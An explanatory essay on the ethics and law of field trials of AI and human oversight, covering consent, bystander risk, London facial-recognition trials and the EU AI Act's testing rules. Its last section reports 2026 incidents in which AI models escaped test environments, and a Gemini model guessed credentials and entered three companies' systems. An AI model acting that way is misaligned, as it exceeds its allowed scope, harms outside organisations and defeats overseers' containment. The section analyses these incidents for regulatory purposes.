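An agency can also be uncertain whether a new procedure is better for claimants on average while knowing the answer for some of them. If laboratory tests show that officials miss most of the AI's errors in translated documents, the agency is not in equipoise about claimants who submit them. It should keep the old procedure for those claimants, even if including them would make the trial more representative.

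### Whose consent counts

The Copenhagen researchers obtained written consent from the dispatchers, whom they defined as the participants, but did not ask the callers or patients. The published article nevertheless describes 654 patients as "enrolled". The regional ethics committee waived the need for ethical approval, although the Danish Patient Safety Authority approved the study.

The dispatchers agreed to the risk of having colleagues examine their mistakes, but their agreement did not cover the risk that a patient would die because nobody recognised a cardiac arrest. Even their agreement might not have been entirely free, because all the dispatchers at the centre took part and some may have found it awkward to refuse an employer.

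Nobody could reasonably have asked callers for consent while someone lay unconscious beside them. American rules for emergency research address this problem by allowing some studies without consent. Researchers must instead consult the community and announce the study beforehand, which takes up none of a caller's time.

A committee reviewing an oversight trial should start with who could be harmed rather than whose behaviour the researchers are measuring. If it treats patients as subjects, it has to decide whether a waiver of consent is justified by weighing the risk to them against the value of the research. It may never consider this if it treats only the overseers as subjects.

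### Bystanders

A study can endanger people who are not its subjects by any ordinary definition. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe who had no research relationship with the company. The car's operator had accepted a job with known hazards, but could not accept those hazards on Herzberg's behalf.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they considered deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. An American ethics panel concluded in 2017 that such a study was not yet justified, partly because volunteers might infect sexual partners or a fetus. The panel's chair, Seema Shah, and colleagues took up the wider problem the following year in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*. American regulations require review boards to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits, but offer little guidance on risks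 to anyone else. A company testing a car with its own money may not need a review board's approval.

A tester cannot get consent from every bystander on a public road. The tester can instead try to keep the risk no higher than the one people already face, but this is hard to demonstrate. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule from the section on staged rollouts, a test fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Until then, the tester has to limit possible harm in other ways, such as by keeping speeds low and adding a second operator.

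Bail trials also put third parties at risk. Defendants might gladly consent to an arrangement that would release more of them, but the victims of any resulting crimes would have had no say. So even unanimous consent from defendants wouldn't settle whether the trial was acceptable.

### Adopting a change for everyone is also an experiment

An agency that introduces an untested arrangement everywhere exposes people to the same unknown risk as a trial does, but without a control group or a stopping rule. In the first section's example, a new arrangement unexpectedly raised errors from 80 to 103 per 1,000 cases. A trial that puts 10,000 cases through the new arrangement would cause about 230 extra errors and would very probably reveal the problem. If the agency adopted the arrangement for all 1.4 million benefit advances in a year, it would cause about 32,000 extra errors and might never discover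 the problem.

Health systems, governments and other organisations with captive audiences decide whether anyone can run randomised experiments there. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2019) argues that these organisations often have an ethical obligation to experiment in order to learn what their policies do.

The public may object to policy experiments. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas such as health care and government programmes. According to their summary, quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, people often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better, even when there was no reason to prefer either. In a British Psychological Society article, the journalist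 Jesse Singal asks why an organisation that may impose a policy on everyone may not impose it on half of them.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) challenged the finding. They report that the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a problem in the statistical analysis. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it.

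Whether people seem to object to an experiment can depend on which ratings are compared. Suppose half of the participants rate policy A at 5 out of 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment at 2, because it might give them the policy they dislike, it scores below both policies' averages. But each person still rates the experiment above the policy they like least, so nobody objects to experimenting as such.

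Comparing averages can exaggerate people's aversion to experiments, so Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. Across five studies with 1,955 participants, people often objected to an experiment even though they approved of each policy in it. The aversion therefore seems real for some people.

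An agency won't learn what works by cancelling the experiment, although some objectors may fairly complain that it should know this before it acts.

### People who cannot decline

The argument for experimenting is weaker when the people involved can't leave. Someone who dislikes a website's experiment can close the page, whereas a defendant can't choose another court and a claimant who needs money for rent can't choose another benefits department. Meyer treats this captivity as a reason why organisations owe people evidence, but it also means that people who go along with an experiment haven't necessarily agreed to it.

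This objection applies just as much to adopting the arrangement for everyone, since nobody can decline that either. It is a stronger argument against the trial when the agency can instead keep the old arrangement while it runs replays and laboratory tests. The comparison between 230 errors and 32,000 supports the trial only if the agency would otherwise have adopted the arrangement for everyone.

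A trial can also be easier to impose on people with little influence. Newspapers and legislators will probably notice a new rule that affects every claimant in the country, but they may not notice one that affects a single office in a poor town. Random assignment across all offices removes much of this worry, although people with identical claims will then get different procedures, which some would consider unfair in itself.

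The Dane County trial is fairly easy to defend against these objections. Defendants could not choose whether the judge saw a score, but each still had a normal hearing before a judge who could ignore it. Other courts were adopting such scores without testing them. Telling defendants about the trial and letting their lawyers contest the printout would make such a design easier to defend. A trial that let software detain people without a hearing would be much harder to justify, however uncertain the researchers were about the result.

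### London's facial-recognition trials

London's police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people in public places, and software compared their faces with a watch-list. When the software found a match, officers decided whether it looked right and whether to stop the person. The police were also looking for real suspects during these trials, and they made arrests. According to Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the police used the cameras openly, put up posters and handed out leaflets.

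In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) reviewed the last six deployments, which they or their fellow researchers had attended, and analysed 42 matches.

| What officers did | What the identity check showed | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the match not credible | No check | 16 |
| Tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | No check | 4 |
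| Stopped the person | Wrong person | 14 |
| Stopped the person | Right person | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 matches and could check 22 of them, of which 8 (36%) were correct. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 59%, but even 59% is poor for a check meant to protect innocent people. Officers accepted at least 14 wrong matches, so even if all 16 matches they dismissed were also wrong, they caught at most 53% of the errors.

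In *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, Davies (2019) reports the review's best-known figure, that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. This figure treats every unconfirmed match as an error. In another case of selective labels, nobody checked the 16 people whom officers dismissed. They were probably mostly innocent, but the records alone show only that between 33% and 81% of the people flagged were innocent.

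The leaflets gave people notice but little choice. Fussey and Murray point out that treating people as suspicious because they avoid the cameras undermines any claim that the others have consented. Finding wanted people requires a real operation, but the police could have measured how well officers check matches by putting volunteers on the watch-list, without stopping 14 people by mistake.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

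Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act govern tests of high-risk AI on real cases before a system goes on the market. activeMind.legal's *Article 60* reproduces the original text, which sets 11 conditions along with further duties. These matter most for oversight tests:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Consent | Subjects must give informed consent |
| Police exception | No consent needed if asking would prevent the test, but the test must have no negative effect on subjects |
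| Outputs | People must be able to reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Duration | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
| Approval | A national authority must approve the plan, and silence for 30 days usually counts as approval |
| Withdrawal | Subjects may leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted |
| Damage | The provider is liable under existing law |

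The police exception is narrower than it looks, because a wrongful stop is surely a negative effect on the person stopped, and an arrest probably is too. To repeat London's trials under this exception, police in an EU country would in effect have to use shadow mode, recording matches without stopping anyone.

How the law applies depends on who counts as a subject. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the Act's definition, a natural person who "participates in testing in real-world conditions". That could mean the dispatchers in Copenhagen, the patients or both. The Act lists emergency-call classification software as high-risk, and a patient in cardiac arrest can't give the consent that Article 60 requires from subjects. If patients are subjects, nobody could lawfully repeat the Copenhagen trial under Article 60 with a new system.

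The wording of Article 61 suggests that by "subjects" the law means affected people. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, subjects must be told how to ask for the AI's decisions to be reversed. That information is useful to a claimant whom the AI would refuse, but not to an official who can override the AI. The accompanying recital also gives the possible consequences for individuals as a reason for the safeguards.

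The consent rule protects claimants but can make the results less reliable. Suppose an agency asks 1,000 claimants to take part and 400 agree. The new arrangement makes errors in 5% of their cases but would make errors in 12% of the other 600, perhaps because people with complicated claims are more wary of taking part. The agency would then measure an error rate of 5%, although the rate for all 1,000 claimants would be 9.2%.

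The time limit also makes rare events hard to study. Article 60 allows a test to run for a year at most, while detecting a gain as small as Copenhagen's would take about seven years at that trial's pace. A provider could test in several cities at once, but each additional city exposes more people to the test.

Article 60 covers systems that are not yet on the market. It doesn't seem to apply when an agency that already uses an AI system decides to check a tenth of its refusals instead of all of them, because the agency is changing the oversight arrangement, not testing a new product. Such a change can itself be dangerous. When Uber cut its crews from two people to one, it removed a check without needing new software.

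### The 2026 amendments

The EU changed these rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extends Article 60 to more kinds of product that already have their own EU safety laws, without overriding other rules on testing them. It also adds Article 60a, which lets each member state permit real-world tests of another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026.

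Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent, but drops the requirement that outputs be reversible. This is realistic, since nobody can reverse a car's failure to brake. It is less clear whose consent is needed. If pedestrians near a test car count as subjects, road tests are impossible, and if they don't, the condition protects the people inside the car but not a pedestrian like Herzberg. National rules must also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so bystanders' protection will depend largely on how each country applies that standard to them.

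The same regulation postpones the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So in December 2026, a company that tests a benefits system on claimants may need their consent, while one that sells the system without such a test doesn't yet have to meet the oversight requirement. The rule for classifying systems as high-risk is also postponed, so lawyers could argue about how strictly Article 60 applies before then. These rules could discourage small tests more than untested adoption, even though untested adoption is riskier.

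Before the EU's AI Act was adopted, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. The final Act does not require such trials. The article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It also recommends keeping a system out of use if overseers can't prevent its biases.

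The proposal would have been easier to carry out in a laboratory than in the field. A maker could randomly assign overseers to different versions of an arrangement and give them recorded cases, without having to ask any claimant for consent. Article 60's consent rule and time limit would constrain a field trial before sale. Requiring laboratory tests would still have been better than requiring a checklist, despite the gap between test results and performance at work.

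### American rules, and the line between research and improvement

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must normally test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and provide human oversight. They can exempt a pilot from these requirements if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, and, where practicable, people can choose whether to take part.

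The words "where practicable" matter most for people with the least choice, since an agency may find it impracticable to let fraud suspects opt out of fraud checks. The memorandum also doesn't bind state courts or private companies, so it would not have covered the Dane County trial or Uber's cars.

Federal research rules, which apply separately, define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An agency that changes its review process only to improve its own service can call the change quality improvement and may avoid ethics review. If it assigns claimants at random and plans to publish the results, it is probably doing research.

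Research-ethics rules can produce odd results, as a dispute over a hospital checklist shows. Intensive-care units in Michigan used the checklist to prevent catheter infections, and infection rates fell by about two-thirds. The project's organisers studied and published the results, and in 2007 American regulators objected that the project was research without proper ethics review. They relented early the next year. They would not have raised this objection against a hospital that introduced the same checklist without measuring its effects.

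A federal agency can study public benefit programmes, including procedures for obtaining benefits, without the usual research requirements if it first lists the project publicly. This exemption could permit a randomised trial of how officials check an AI's refusals. It also removes the requirement for an independent board to review whether the trial is fair to claimants, so the agency would do well to request that review anyway.

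Whether an agency calls a change research, a pilot or an upgrade matters less than what the change could do to people. If the agency removes a human check from 10,000 refusals, the claimants face the same risk under any of those names.

In Europe, even a silent trial, in which no doctor sees the model's output, may require patients' consent. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that technical checks unrelated to a medical system's clinical purpose may count as development, which the Act exempts. It lists silent data capture on site among the ways a company might try to get around the rules. A hospital that runs a model on current patients to see whether it diagnoses them correctly is doing more than a technical check, so it could need their consent under Article 60.

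### Tests that reached outsiders by accident

A test can affect outsiders even when its designers don't intend it to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

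Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test found information online, guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies. Google said the model believed the credentials were within the scope of the test.

These companies and their users were bystanders, like pedestrians near a test car, but the testers had less reason to think about them because a simulated environment is supposed to contain no one. Ethics boards make a similar assumption when they treat a study on a computer as harmless. For an AI agent that can act, the assumption holds only if the barrier around the test works. A company that might be wrong about the barrier needs some of the precautions of a live trial, such as a person who can cut the connection and a plan for warning outsiders.

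The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

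Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exemption for research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident, because both happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

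The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a simulated test becomes a real-world one if the model escapes. The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. A model that breaks into a stranger's server is acting in the real world, but the testers did not plan to gather data there. Read literally, the definition fits a careful trial with consenting claimants better than it fits an accident that harms people who did not know about the test.

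Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. In that case, regulators might learn of the next escape only if the company chooses to tell them or the victim notices.
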